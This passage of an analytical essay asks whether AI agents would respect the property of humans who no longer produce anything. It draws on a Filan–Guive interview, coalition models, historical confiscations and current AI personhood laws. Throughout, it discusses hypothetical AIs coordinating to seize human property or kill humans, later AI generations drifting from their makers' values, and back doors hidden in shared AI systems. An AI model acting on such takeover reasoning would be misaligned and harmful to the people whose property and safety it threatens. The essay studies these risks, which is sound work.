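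The example shows that property can be secure despite a huge gap in sophistication. But Amazon has no army, and the police who protect the ice-cream seller don't work for Amazon. The East India Company had its own army, and after the company took over tax collection in Bengal in 1765, its agents often forced local weavers, who understood trade well, to sell cloth at prices the agents set.

Filan objected instead that the example showed only that few differences in ability amount to a new kind of coordination, not that there were none left to find. Language and trade separate humans from other animals, and it would be a strange coincidence if the first species to build a technological civilisation had already discovered every advance of that size. AIs might one day cooperate in a way that humans couldn't join, just as ants can't join a market. Filan admitted that he couldn't say what it would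 be, and Guive allowed him some leeway because humans weren't supposed to be able to understand it.

Guive replied that there may be no such leap, that some useful AIs might not manage it either, and that humans might be able to upgrade themselves. He added that even if AIs found one another much easier to deal with than people, that would be a reason to avoid hiring humans, but not to take their capital.

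AI agents have a reason to uphold the law that protects human property as long as it also protects their own wealth. An ice-cream seller has never needed access to Amazon's internal systems to keep his property secure, because he and Amazon rely on the same courts. If AI agents moved their property into a system that only they could use, the old law would protect only humans, and no powerful agent would lose anything by letting it lapse.

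## The precedent argument: who would be next

Guive thinks AI agents would not let the law lapse for humans alone, because each agent would wonder who was next. For this argument to work, AI agents must own property and want it to stay secure. Robbing humans must also make property in general less secure, and the agents must lose more from that than they would gain from the robbery.

AI agents don't legally own anything yet, so Guive wants governments to change the law. He argues that once AIs own things, they don't need to be fond of humans to care about property. An AI that only wanted paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and joining a revolution would put all of this at risk. He concedes that owning property would not restrain an AI with the goals of a serial killer.

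AIs wouldn't need human instincts to respect property either, because humans have no strong instinct for it. Guive cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who described hunter-gatherers making successful hunters give their kill to the group, and ridiculing, shunning or even murdering those who refused. People adopted modern property rules because the rules helped them work together, and AIs could do the same. But the hunter-gatherers also show that a society can agree on rules that leave little room for private property. AIs will need some rules, but not necessarily ours. The woman with the index fund would do fairly well under the hunter-gatherers' rules, because people who caught nothing would still be fed.

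### Why nobody seizes Alaska

Guive estimates Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each American who lives elsewhere. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because everyone else would start to worry about their own property. A restaurant owner who expects to lose the restaurant may not bother to clean the floors, and if enough owners neglected their businesses like this, even people who kept everything would find less to buy.

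In the AXRP interview, Guive said he was offering Alaska as a hypothetical, not as evidence. The example is most useful for showing how the woman differs from an Alaskan, and Filan pointed to two differences. Alaskans own a lot of guns and would make an invasion difficult, while she could do very little to resist. Americans elsewhere are also in much the same position as Alaskans, so a rule that lets 49 states rob the fiftieth could be used against anyone. An AI agent is less like the woman because it will never be a human living off a fund, though it might one day own property when nobody needs its work.

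Americans also have friends and relatives in Alaska. AIs might feel a similar attachment to humans, and Guive thinks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, already does. Filan doubted that this revealed much about other companies' models, and Guive didn't want to rely on it. Alaskans also produce oil and fish that other Americans buy. A closer match for the woman's position would be an Alaska full of pensioners with no guns and no relatives in other states.

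### Owners who produce nothing

Filan's main objection follows from that last difference. Property rights are valuable because they let economic agents coordinate and give them a reason to invest. Humans who do nothing useful contribute to neither coordination nor investment, so AIs could rob only those humans, and an AI that was still working would have no reason to think it would be robbed next.

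Guive replied that working AIs may not always be working. He imagined three grades of AI and thought the weakest would be alarmed to see humans robbed, because newer models might one day make it useless too. He also suggested, without putting much weight on it, that some AIs might want to retire.

The two then considered AIs that never become obsolete. Filan supposed that such AIs do 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent and humans do none. The strongest AIs have no reason to fear being robbed next, but they employ the weaker ones or trade with them. Guive thought that robbing humans might provoke something like a general strike among the weaker AIs, or at least make them unwilling to work for the same wages.

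This could happen without any organisation. Suppose a weaker AI is saving its wages for 50 years, and the robbery raises its estimate of the chance of losing its savings in any given year from 0.2 per cent to 2 per cent. The chance that its savings last the 50 years then falls from 90 per cent to 36 per cent. It would need about two and a half times the pay to expect the same savings at the end, so it has less reason to work at the old wage. The threat is weaker if the AIs care little about the future, because an AI that spends its wages as soon as it gets them has no savings to lose.

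Filan raised a more brutal possibility, that the strongest AIs might kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. AIs have more to gain from conquest than the Americans who conquered Alaska, who couldn't fill it with copies of themselves. Guive answered that computers are easier to break than land, and that weaker AIs who expected an attack might blow up their own data centre to leave nothing to steal. Filan thought valuable computers would probably be better guarded, and they left the question open. Guive's better answer was that small models may always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, so an AI that destroyed them would have to build more.

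However, weaker AIs can threaten a strike only while the strongest AIs need their work, and that need also gives the strongest AIs a good reason not to rob them. The strongest AIs could rob the woman and promise to leave every working AI alone, and the promise would be believable for as long as they needed the work. The weaker AIs would be alarmed only if they were thinking about a time when they will be as useless as she is.

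Humans are already in something like this position, since stronger agents may one day decide how to treat us. Filan pointed out that people still kill pigs without worrying that AIs will follow their example. Guive replied that most people have never thought about future AIs, whereas AIs will certainly know that better ones are coming. He added that animals don't respect a rule against killing, so sparing them wouldn't be part of a mutual arrangement. Filan answered that the argument had always depended on what the strong feared from somebody stronger, not on how the victims behaved.

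Filan's impression is that vegetarianism is more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but that most still eat meat. These are the people most likely to have thought about the precedent, and few seem to have changed their diet because of it. Guive said he might become vegetarian again. Pigs have never owned anything, so this is weak evidence about property, but it suggests that an agent can recognize the precedent without acting on it.

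### Who is safe inside a ruling coalition

Fear of being next can protect weak members of a group, and economists have worked out which ones. *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007) models a society in which nobody can make a binding promise and everyone has a known amount of power. Any group with more than half the total power can expel the rest and divide the income among its members in proportion to their power. The remaining members can then do the same to one another.

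A coalition is stable if no subgroup with more than half of its power is itself stable. Because this definition refers to itself, we apply it to the smallest groups first and work upwards. An agent alone is always stable. Two agents with unequal power do not form a stable coalition, because the stronger one has more than half the power and expels the weaker.

Suppose three AI agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5. None has a majority of the total of 12, but any two could expel the third. The stronger of those two would then expel the weaker. Each agent can foresee this, so all three stay. Here the precedent argument works as Guive hopes.

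If the woman joins with a power of 0.1, the three agents have 12 of the total 12.1 and are stable without her, so they expel her and no one else. Her expulsion doesn't make any of them less safe, because the balance of power among them doesn't change.

Someone fairly weak can still be safe if others need her to keep the balance. Suppose three agents have powers of 1, 3 and 4. The strongest has exactly half of the total, which isn't a majority. If the middle agent let the strongest expel the weakest, the strongest would have 4 out of 7 and could then expel the middle agent too. The middle agent therefore protects the weakest to protect itself. But if the weakest had only 0.9, the strongest would have slightly more than half of 7.9 and could expel both others at once.

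An owner with almost no power is never protected this way, unless two rivals are so evenly matched that her tiny contribution decides between them. Consider any coalition that includes her. If the other members would be stable without her, they would expel her, since they have nearly all the power. If they would be unstable without her, some stable subgroup has more than half of their combined power. Her power is too small to deprive that subgroup of its majority, so it could take over even while she was a member. The coalition is therefore unstable in both cases. The same proof covers billions of humans if their combined power is negligible.

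Even the stronger members are safe only if the others think ahead. In *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin extend the model to an unlimited number of rounds and find that the fear of later expulsion no longer deters members from expelling each other when they care too little about the future. In the example with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the weakest agent gets a quarter of the income every year. If it helps the agent with power 4 expel the agent with power 5, and its partner expels it a year later, it gets three sevenths of the income for that year and nothing afterwards. It will help if its discount factor is below about 0.42.

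Acemoglu and colleagues also find that ruling coalitions are larger in dictatorships than in democracies, where a bare majority can form without its members fearing a later purge. If the three agents could trust one another's promises, those with 3 and 4 could safely shut out the agent with 5. So if AIs become much better than humans at making binding agreements, they may lose one of their reasons for sparing weaker agents.

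The model may fit a human-led state better than an economy of AIs. If the machines are obedient and own nothing, they have no savings to lose and won't strike. Only other people can fear being next, mainly the ministers, generals and rich supporters around the ruler. They may spare one another for the same reason the three agents do, but none of them needs the woman's presence to be safe.

### What onlookers would have to conclude

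The model leaves out two things that matter to Guive. In the model, income stays the same however many people the coalition expels, so nobody stops working or investing out of fear. Everyone also already knows that the others will expel anyone they safely can, so they learn nothing from an expulsion. The precedent argument can be right only if a seizure changes what other owners believe.

Suppose a weaker AI isn't sure what the strongest AIs are like, and then sees them rob the humans. Its beliefs might change like this:

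| What the strongest AIs would do | Before the seizure | After the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Rob nobody | 90% | 0% |
| Rob only owners who produce nothing | 8% | 80% |
| Rob anyone they safely can | 2% | 20% |

The seizure rules out the most reassuring possibility, and the ratio between the other two is still four to one. The weaker AI now thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is dealing with robbers who would take its property too, so it might well ask for higher wages or move its savings.

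The result depends heavily on the AI's starting beliefs. If it had put the chance of indiscriminate robbers at only 0.1 per cent and the chance of selective ones at 9.9 per cent, its fear would also rise tenfold, but only to 1 per cent. If it had always assumed that the strongest AIs would rob useless owners when they got the chance, it would learn nothing new from the seizure. It would also learn little if it could read other AIs' code well enough to know beforehand whom each would rob. The precedent argument therefore works best where AIs start out trusting one another to respect property and cannot predict one another's behaviour from their code.

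Guive expects AIs to learn from Martin Niemöller, the German pastor whose poem begins with the Nazis coming for other people. Niemöller supported Hitler at first and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Guive concludes that people protect themselves by not violating others' rights. But Niemöller first thought the regime would target only some groups, and he didn't change his mind until it reached people close to him. To save the woman's fund, AIs would need to reach his conclusion before anyone robbed her.

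Even an AI that feels safe may have reason to worry about how others would react to a robbery. If weaker AIs feared being robbed next and stopped lending or investing, it would lose business even if their fears were groundless. In a bank run, likewise, a customer who thinks the bank is sound still withdraws her money because she expects others to withdraw theirs. The prospect of losing business is probably the best reason for a strong AI to avoid a robbery that threatens nobody else.

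### After a first breach

As with Cherokee removal, those who gain from a robbery may bear little of the harm. Suppose taking the woman's fund and others like it would bring one AI 10 and cost all AI owners together 1,000. If that AI owns 0.5% of all AI property, its share of the cost is 5, so it still gains 5 overall.

A first robbery could also set off the chain reaction that Filan feared. Other agents would learn that robbers can get away with it, and owners who expect to lose their property may take someone else's while there is still some left.

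How far robbery spreads depends on how many more robberies each one causes. Suppose 200 AIs are watching, and each robbery gives each of them an extra 0.3 per cent chance of committing another. Each robbery then causes 0.6 more on average. Counting the first, an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 robberies occur before the spread dies out. If the extra chance is 1 per cent, each robbery causes two more on average, and the spread has about a 20 per cent chance of dying out by itself.

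These figures are only illustrations, but they show why the response to the first robbery matters so much. If other AIs quickly punish the robber and return what it took, onlookers may be less likely to try the same thing. But AIs would have to spend resources on the policing that Guive hopes for, and each would prefer to leave it to the others.

The prospect of a chain reaction supports the precedent argument only if AIs believe that a robbery of humans would spread to AIs. They would then have more reason to prevent the first robbery. If they think the robberies would stop at humans, each has a reason to hurry and get a share.

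### Giving AIs something to lose

Guive's proposal would give property rights only to AIs whose goals are fairly consistent across situations. At the beginning of 2026, he thought current models lacked such goals. AIs that qualified could refuse tasks, demand wages, make contracts and own shares, bonds or land. Humans could no longer own these AIs, but they could own the companies that train them and the chips they run on. Salib and Goldstein propose similar rights.

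An AI with savings has more to lose from a revolution than one without. Guive also thinks denying AIs any rights would unite very different AIs against humans by giving them a common grievance. Slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing. In 1804, for example, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who had led Haiti to independence after a slave revolt, ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

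AIs need a reason to join the human legal system before they can manage without it. Dwarkesh thinks they will have one, since humans own the factories, power contracts and computing power that the first advanced AIs will need. Firms that lease these from humans would grow faster than AIs trying to build their own civilisation in a desert. This gives AIs a good reason to join at the start, but less reason to stay once they have built their own factories.

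Companies might also have little reason to build AIs that can keep their wages. Suppose an AI costs 100 to train and will earn 300 over its working life, after paying to run itself. A company entitled to a tenth of that would get 30 and wouldn't build the AI, because it needs at least a third to recover the training cost. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) covers the same problem, and in the later interview Guive recalled Filan asking Salib whether AI rights were secretly a proposal to pause AI development.

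Guive's first answer is that companies could train AIs to hand over their wages willingly. If AIs could keep their wages, a company that failed to do this would lose money straight away. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to solve alignment, the problem of making AIs want what their developers intend. At present, he argues, a company that builds a rebellious AI bears only part of the risk, because a revolt would endanger everybody. He compares this to an argument made in Virginia's legislature after Nat Turner's slave rebellion of 1831, that slaveholding was like keeping a tiger farm, where the owner makes the profit and the neighbours share the danger.

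Filan replied that a company able to make AIs give away their wages could presumably make them do whatever it liked, so property rights would add little to human safety. Guive agreed, provided the ability was certain to last. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align, but thinks later generations may drift away from their makers' values. Property rights would then protect humans after alignment had stopped working. But a company earns its money from the early, obedient generations, and those may have little property of their own when the drift begins.

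As a compromise, the law could entitle the company to part of an AI's earnings, much like a tax or a shareholding. A larger share would make AIs more profitable to build but leave them less to lose. Guive accepts that if companies got no such share and alignment turned out to be hard, the proposal would act as a pause. A government that wanted obedient machines could refuse to adopt the proposal, so it offers the woman little protection from a human-led state that already commands its AI.

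### Whether AIs would need humans in the bargain

Matthew Barnett made a similar case for AI rights in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in the comments. Byrnes compared granting these rights to stopping burglars by giving them the money. An AI that wants paperclips can get more of them by owning property, but it can get still more by also stealing when nobody is looking. Some AIs will gain by breaking the law, whatever it permits.

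Barnett answered that theft and fraud usually fail, because societies change their rules when cheating becomes profitable. Byrnes thinks this underrates the role of human psychology. In his view, nearly everyone wants to fit in with their culture and never seriously considers how to get away with a crime, so societies need to restrain only the small minority who don't care about fitting in. If most AIs lacked this motive, the police and judges might also be looking for crimes they could get away with. He also argued that if AIs don't care about humans, all of them could gain by agreeing to kill us and share our property, and that very capable AIs could probably reach such an agreement.

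Barnett replied that humans will become less of an obstacle as they become less powerful, so AIs will have less reason to attack them, just as modern people rarely have any reason to fight hunter-gatherers. This is a reasonable argument that AIs won't exterminate humans, but a weaker argument that they won't take human property. Hunter-gatherers lost most of their land to people who had no quarrel with them but wanted to farm it.

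*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that AIs could coordinate with one another and leave humans out. They might also merge, or build a single successor to pursue their combined goals. Guive doubts that either would be easy, because one AI could hide a back door in anything they built together, and less sophisticated AIs might be unable to inspect it. His doubts are reasonable, but they concern whether AIs can trust one another completely. To take humans' property, AIs would only need to trust one another enough to expect that they won't take each other's property next.

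Both sides agree that the argument fails if one AI overtakes everyone else. Guive's estimate of that risk relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which AI systems improve their own software. The result depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Guive thinks there is about an even chance that r has recently been above 1, but that it would fall during such an explosion, because there would be no time to build more chips or collect much new data from the outside world. He puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent. Without one, he expects AIs to join the economy gradually, because they are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. As one example, he noted in January 2026 that the smartest AIs struggled with online shopping. OpenAI's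 Dots were making purchases by the autumn, so AIs may need human partners for less time than he expected.

Guive told Filan that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement was roughly 5 to 10 per cent if governments adopted his proposal, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. These are personal guesses, and he works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI labs. They also don't measure the woman's risk of losing her fund, since he expects wars and revolutions to continue and thinks some people will lose their property in them even if humanity as a whole is safe.

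## General rules and the lines where they break

How much an AI agent would worry about the seizure of the woman's fund depends on why it was taken. If the takers wanted the fund because it held shares in a chip factory, an agent with similar shares might be next, but if they took it because she is human, the agent would not need to worry about its own property.

A rule is general if it applies to everyone in a certain situation and doesn't name any person or group. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller made generality the first requirement of a legal system. He told of a king who decides every case separately and so fails to make any law. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Friedrich Hayek argued that general rules protect freedom because lawmakers who can't foresee whom a rule will affect can't use it to harm a particular person.

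The US Constitution protects the generality of laws in several ways. It bans bills of attainder, acts in which a legislature punishes particular people without a trial. English parliaments had used such acts to execute opponents and take their estates. The Fourteenth Amendment promises every person the equal protection of the laws, and the Fifth requires the government to pay for private property taken for public use. One of these safeguards can apply when another does not. In 1974 Congress passed an act that named Richard Nixon and took control of his papers and tapes. The Supreme Court held that this was not a bill of attainder, because a former president under investigation was "a legitimate class of one". An appeals court later ruled that the government still had to pay him, and the government settled with his estate for $18 million in 2000.

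General rules also make a selective seizure easy to notice. When one rule protects all owners, nobody can take the woman's fund without breaking that rule or writing an exception to it. Other owners can see either happen without knowing anything about her, which makes it easier for them to agree that a theft has occurred. If each owner instead held property under a separate grant from the ruler, the others could infer little about their own grants from the loss of hers.

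### A rule that names nobody

Suppose a legislature controlled by AI agents passes this law: "The assets of entities that have produced nothing for ten years revert to the common fund." The law mentions neither humans nor AIs, but if every AI works and no human does, it takes all of the humans' assets and no one else's.

The wording does give her some protection, because an AI might one day stop working too. Suppose humans own 10 per cent of all assets, and the common fund shares them out among working AIs in proportion to what each already owns. Each AI becomes about 11 per cent richer. If it later falls idle for ten years, it loses everything. Ignoring the delay before that happens, an AI whose chance of falling idle is p expects to gain only if

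(1 − p)/(1 − h) > 1,

where h is the human share of all assets. This simplifies to p < h. An AI should therefore oppose the law if it thinks it has more than a 10 per cent chance of falling idle. If humans owned only 1 per cent of assets, a 1 per cent chance would be enough. Dilution makes humans slightly safer here, since there is less to share out.

However, whoever drafts the law can choose a test that no AI will ever fail. A law against "owners who need sleep" would be just as general in form, and p would be zero. Germany's 1902 tariff similarly set a special duty for brown or dappled cows that had grazed at least 800 metres above sea level for a month each summer. This favoured Swiss cows without mentioning Switzerland.

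California used the method against people. Its Alien Land Law of 1913 barred "aliens ineligible to citizenship" from owning farmland. Federal law at the time let only white immigrants and those of African descent become citizens, so the ban fell mainly on the Japanese. Many families got around the ban by putting land in the names of their American-born children. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1923, but California's supreme court struck it down in 1952.

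Judges can choose to look beyond the wording of a law. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court considered a San Francisco rule that required a permit to run a laundry in a wooden building. Officials had refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved nearly everyone else, and the court ruled that this denied the Chinese applicants equal protection.

Hayek knew that general rules must sometimes treat groups differently. He thought a distinction acceptable if people both inside and outside the group recognised it as justified. Humans would reject the ten-year rule, but Hayek's test protects them only if somebody asks their opinion and has to act on it.

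### Why a clean boundary is dangerous

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Both choices were prominent, and people expected others to notice them too, though neither was better than the alternatives.

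Boundaries between groups can be focal points in the same way, because a rule could stop applying on one side without threatening those on the other. Katja Grace thinks a clean boundary between humans and AIs would weaken the law's protection in two ways. If everyone expects AIs to side with AIs, a plotter doesn't have to risk exposure by approaching recruits one by one. And a seizure that stops at an obvious boundary looks like a special case, so onlookers don't come to expect another. Grace therefore recommends a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, with plenty of trade and friendship between them. She thinks it would be a terrible mistake to give humans and robots different laws from the start.

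Guive accepts that AIs might settle on a different rule, and considers three: property rights could belong only to a single superintelligence, only to agents with superhuman skill at coordination, or only to AIs. In a gradual transition with many kinds of AI, the boundary around the best coordinators would be unclear, because an AI of middling skill couldn't be sure which side it was on. He also doubts that AIs would unite against humans simply because there is a boundary between the two groups. Most natural divisions don't lead to war, and coalitions might mix humans with AIs or set some AIs against others.

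His argument works better for the second rule than for the third, because a middling AI has reason to fear a rule that favours the best coordinators, but no AI has reason to fear one that favours all AIs. Variety among AIs doesn't blur the line between AIs and humans much. Only people with machine parts, or AIs that began as copies of human minds, would be hard to classify.

Mixed ownership may also protect humans less than it seems to. Seizing a whole company would hurt both its human and AI shareholders, but a modern share register lists every holder, so the taker could cancel the woman's units and leave an AI's units in the same fund untouched.

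### Aryanisation

Jews owned about 100,000 businesses in Germany in 1933. Boycotts and threats made many owners sell cheaply or close, and by April 1938 Jews still owned only about 40,000. After the pogrom that November, the government banned Jews from running shops, forced the sale of their remaining companies and imposed a collective "fine" of one billion Reichsmarks. From November 1941, the state automatically confiscated whatever Jews still owned when it deported them abroad.

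Having non-Jewish partners gave Jewish owners little protection. The boundary between Jewish and non-Jewish companies was unclear, so officials defined it in a decree of June 1938 that treated a company as Jewish if even one member of its supervisory board was Jewish, or if Jews owned more than a quarter of its capital.

Historians disagree about how secure other owners were. Buchheim and Scherner (2006) argue in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* that private industrial firms could still largely decide what to produce and where to invest, and that the state generally respected freedom of contract, even in war-related projects. The regime also sold state holdings in banks and steelmakers to private investors. The historian Peter Hayes calls such claims about corporate freedom "half-truths" that distract from a spiral of intervention. The aircraft maker Hugo Junkers, who wasn't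 Jewish, had to surrender his patents and control of his company in 1933. Still, most non-Jewish industrialists kept their companies, and many bought Jewish-owned ones at low prices.

German output grew quickly in the 1930s, largely because of rearmament. The best evidence of economic damage concerns the loss of managers, not the seizure of assets. *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) found lasting falls in share prices, dividends and returns on assets at large corporations that expelled senior Jewish managers. The expulsions cut total market value by about 1.8 per cent of Germany's gross national product. Losing highly educated managers and those with links to other companies did the most damage.

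### Interned Japanese Americans

Executive Order 9066, which Franklin Roosevelt signed in February 1942, led to the internment of Japanese Americans, although it named no group. It let military commanders exclude "any or all persons" from areas they chose. The army used it to remove more than 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, most of them US citizens.

Japanese American families interned during the Second World War often had only days to sell or store what they owned, and many lost more later through theft, fraud or missed mortgage payments. The US government didn't formally confiscate most of their property. Families filed claims for $148 million under a 1948 act, and the government paid about $37 million. In 1988 Congress apologised and awarded $20,000 to each survivor.

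Other owners seem to have felt as secure as before. White farmers took over some of the land, and an official of the Salinas growers' association told the *Saturday Evening Post* that its members wanted the Japanese gone for selfish reasons. The authorities interned some German and Italian immigrants, but case by case. Even people of Japanese ancestry weren't interned en masse everywhere. In Hawaii, where they made up more than a third of the population and the economy needed their labour, the army detained fewer than 2,000 people.

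Japanese American farmers had grown about 40 per cent of California's commercial vegetable crops, so their removal must have caused local losses. Those losses do not appear in the national figures because war production raised US output by almost a fifth in 1942.

### Uganda's expulsion of Asians

In August 1972 Idi Amin gave Uganda's Asians 90 days to leave. They made up about 1 per cent of the population and received perhaps a fifth of national income. Amin wavered over whether to exempt Ugandan citizens, and officials rejected many people's citizenship papers on technical grounds. The government handed out more than 5,600 of their firms, farms and estates, many to soldiers and Amin's supporters.

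This seizure did spread. Within months Amin had nationalised British-owned companies and tea estates, and his soldiers later robbed and killed African Ugandans who had money. But ownership was becoming less secure before the expulsion. In 1970 the previous president, Milton Obote, announced that the state would take a 60 per cent stake in the country's largest companies.

Uganda's manufacturing output fell by about two thirds between 1972 and 1979. Many of the new owners had never run a business, and some sold the stock and closed the shop. Fear of further seizures surely discouraged investment too, but we can't separate its effect in the figures from the loss of experienced owners or the general violence of Amin's rule. Uganda began returning large numbers of properties to Asians in the 1990s.

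### What the three seizures imply for the precedent argument

The German and American cases count against the precedent argument. Millions of owners saw the state strip their neighbours of property and went on saving and investing, because they could tell they belonged to a different group. Some even bid for the victims' property. If AIs reason the same way, they could see human property seized without asking for higher wages or moving their savings.

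Uganda supports the argument, and the longer German record partly supports it. Both governments used the same methods on one group and then on others. The Nazis confiscated the property of communists and trade unions in 1933, and after 1939 took farms and businesses from Poles. But the later victims usually belonged to another easily named group, such as the British or the Poles. Owners who didn't belong to such a group had less to fear, at least in Germany. An AI might therefore worry less that any owner could be next than that it belongs to some other easily named group, such as older models or the products of a rival company.

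The economic losses also offer the woman limited reassurance, because much of the documented damage came from driving out people who managed companies, grew vegetables or ran shops. A taker who learned from these cases might conclude that robbing productive people causes economic losses, and not apply that lesson to her.

### Where the law draws the line now

American law already distinguishes humans from AIs, and several states are making the distinction explicit. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to rule out legal personhood for AI, and that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them. The laws have little immediate effect because AI systems had no rights to lose, but they stop judges from recognising any. Tennessee's, which became law in April 2026, excludes software, hardware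 and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025).

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further on property. It would prevent AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Whatever an AI produced would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. AI systems also couldn't serve as directors or managers of a company. As of August 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* committee page listed three hearings but no vote, and the bill will lapse unless it passes before the legislature's term ends this month. Missouri has considered a very similar bill.

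Oklahoma's House passed its version by 94 votes to 2 in March. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises these measures for having no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing the science. It also notes that some treat AI as an afterthought. A Washington bill, introduced after voters in one city gave a river legal rights, lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects.

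Delaware is moving in the other direction with its artificial intelligence company, or AIC. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a 30-month trial in which a committee would admit each company. An AIC would have to hold enough capital, keep a log of its activities and warn trading partners that the state doesn't endorse it. It couldn't do banking, and officials could suspend it. Nay runs the firm leading the project, and Patibanda-Sanchez, as Delaware's secretary of state, would sit on the committee, so neither is a neutral judge of it. Since an AIC's owner needn't be a person, one AIC might own another unless the final rules prevent it.

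Argentina's government sent Congress a bolder plan in May 2026. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) explains that the plan would let AI agents run a company with no shareholders, though a human founder would have unlimited liability for its initial obligations. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody would be clearly accountable for the company's decisions. President Javier Milei replied that a defined legal category would make AI-run companies easier to regulate. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that by August the government planned to amend the bill, which was still in a Senate committee, to require a responsible person or company.

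### Whether AIs should own things

Guive thinks that denying AIs rights makes "AIs versus humans" the obvious way to divide the world. Ohio's bill shows how this could affect property. If only humans and their companies can own anything, a law that moved all private property into a common fund would be perfectly general but would take only from humans. The precedent argument would not apply, because no AI would lose anything.

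The case against granting rights is that AIs would become rivals with their own wealth. AI Frontiers opposes the bans but accepts that a powerful AI could use property and contracts to gain wealth and political influence at everyone else's expense. Since AIs are easy to copy, a single company could also create huge numbers of new legal persons. AI Frontiers suggests narrower bans, such as on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. These would slow the growth of a rival class, but they would also keep AIs from holding the kinds of property that the woman most needs them to defend.

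AI-run companies with human owners would mix humans and AIs within each company, as Grace recommends, but they would also divide every company between a human who is entitled to the profits and an AI that controls the money. Arbel and colleagues would require a digital certificate, held by an AI manager, for every action of an A-corp. This would make it easier to trace harm back to the company's human owners. It would also give AI managers a shared interest in a rule that let companies stop paying their owners, which would leave the companies' own property secure.

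Argentina's draft companies law would require companies that operate through AI without employees to include the word "Automated" in their names, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Customers would know what they were dealing with, but the label would also help anyone who wanted a law that treated automated companies differently from others.

The safer policy for the woman depends on who might rob her. If AI agents act for themselves, she is better off when they own property under the same law as she does. If a human-led state commands obedient AI, a ban on AI ownership may help her a little, because the ruler's generals and rich supporters would then hold their wealth under the same rules as she does. A general seizure would hurt them too, so the ruler would have to draw some other line, such as one between supporters and everyone else.

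## Children and retirees as owners without power

Young children and frail old people own a great deal, and most of them keep it, though they have little power to defend it. A six-year-old can't fight, strike or vote, and a man with advanced dementia may not remember what he owns. A ruler who wanted to take their property could easily identify them by age from their birth certificates. Hanson compared humans in a robot economy to retirees, so what protects retirees' property today is relevant to whether humans would keep theirs.

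The law lets other people manage these owners' property for the owners' benefit. A trustee holds assets in his own name but must use them for a beneficiary. A court can authorize a guardian to manage the affairs of someone who can't. In England and Wales, people can choose an attorney in advance, in case they lose the ability to handle their money. If they lose it without having chosen anyone, the Court of Protection can appoint a deputy. A manager who misuses the money may have to repay it, and one who steals it can go to prison.

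Sometimes a court holds the money. The Ministry of Justice's *Funds in Court in England and Wales Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) puts the total at £4.6 billion, including damages for children and the assets of adults who lack the capacity to manage them. Staff review each child's account every year and send a statement three weeks before the child turns 18. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who reports to Parliament, audits the balances.

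The government also makes some money from the arrangement, which the owners are unlikely to notice. In the year to February 2026 it earned £164.5 million in interest on the funds, and the owners' share was £135.9 million. The difference helps pay for the service, and the government keeps any surplus. Since 2024 it has also been able to keep money that has been dormant for 30 years, at which point the owner loses any right to it. The first such transfer brought in £39.6 million.

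### Who watches the guardian

The Office of the Public Guardian, a government agency, supervises deputies in England and Wales and reads the reports they file each year. Its *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives its caseload as 66,486. Its register lists 10.6 million powers of attorney, many not yet in use. The agency doesn't routinely supervise attorneys, so it usually learns of a dishonest one only if a relative, nurse or bank clerk reports a concern.

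Reports of concern rose by 17 per cent in 2025–26. The agency assessed the risk within two days in 97 per cent of cases. But its investigations took an average of 198 working days, against a target of 70, so a dishonest attorney could empty a bank account long before one ended.

In the United States, courts have often done little to supervise guardians in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates public programmes for Congress, surveyed the states in 2004. Its report *Guardianships* found that every state required courts by law to oversee guardians. Most states made guardians file reports but did not specify that a court had to review them.

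A later report with the same main title, GAO's *Guardianships* (2010), examined 20 cases in which guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 people, most of them elderly. Kornicki (2026) points out in *Court-appointed guardianship abuse was found wherever the GAO looked* that courts never oversaw the guardian after the appointment in 12 of the 20 cases. GAO's investigators also applied to become guardians in four states under two invented identities, one with a dead person's Social Security number, and met the requirements in all four.

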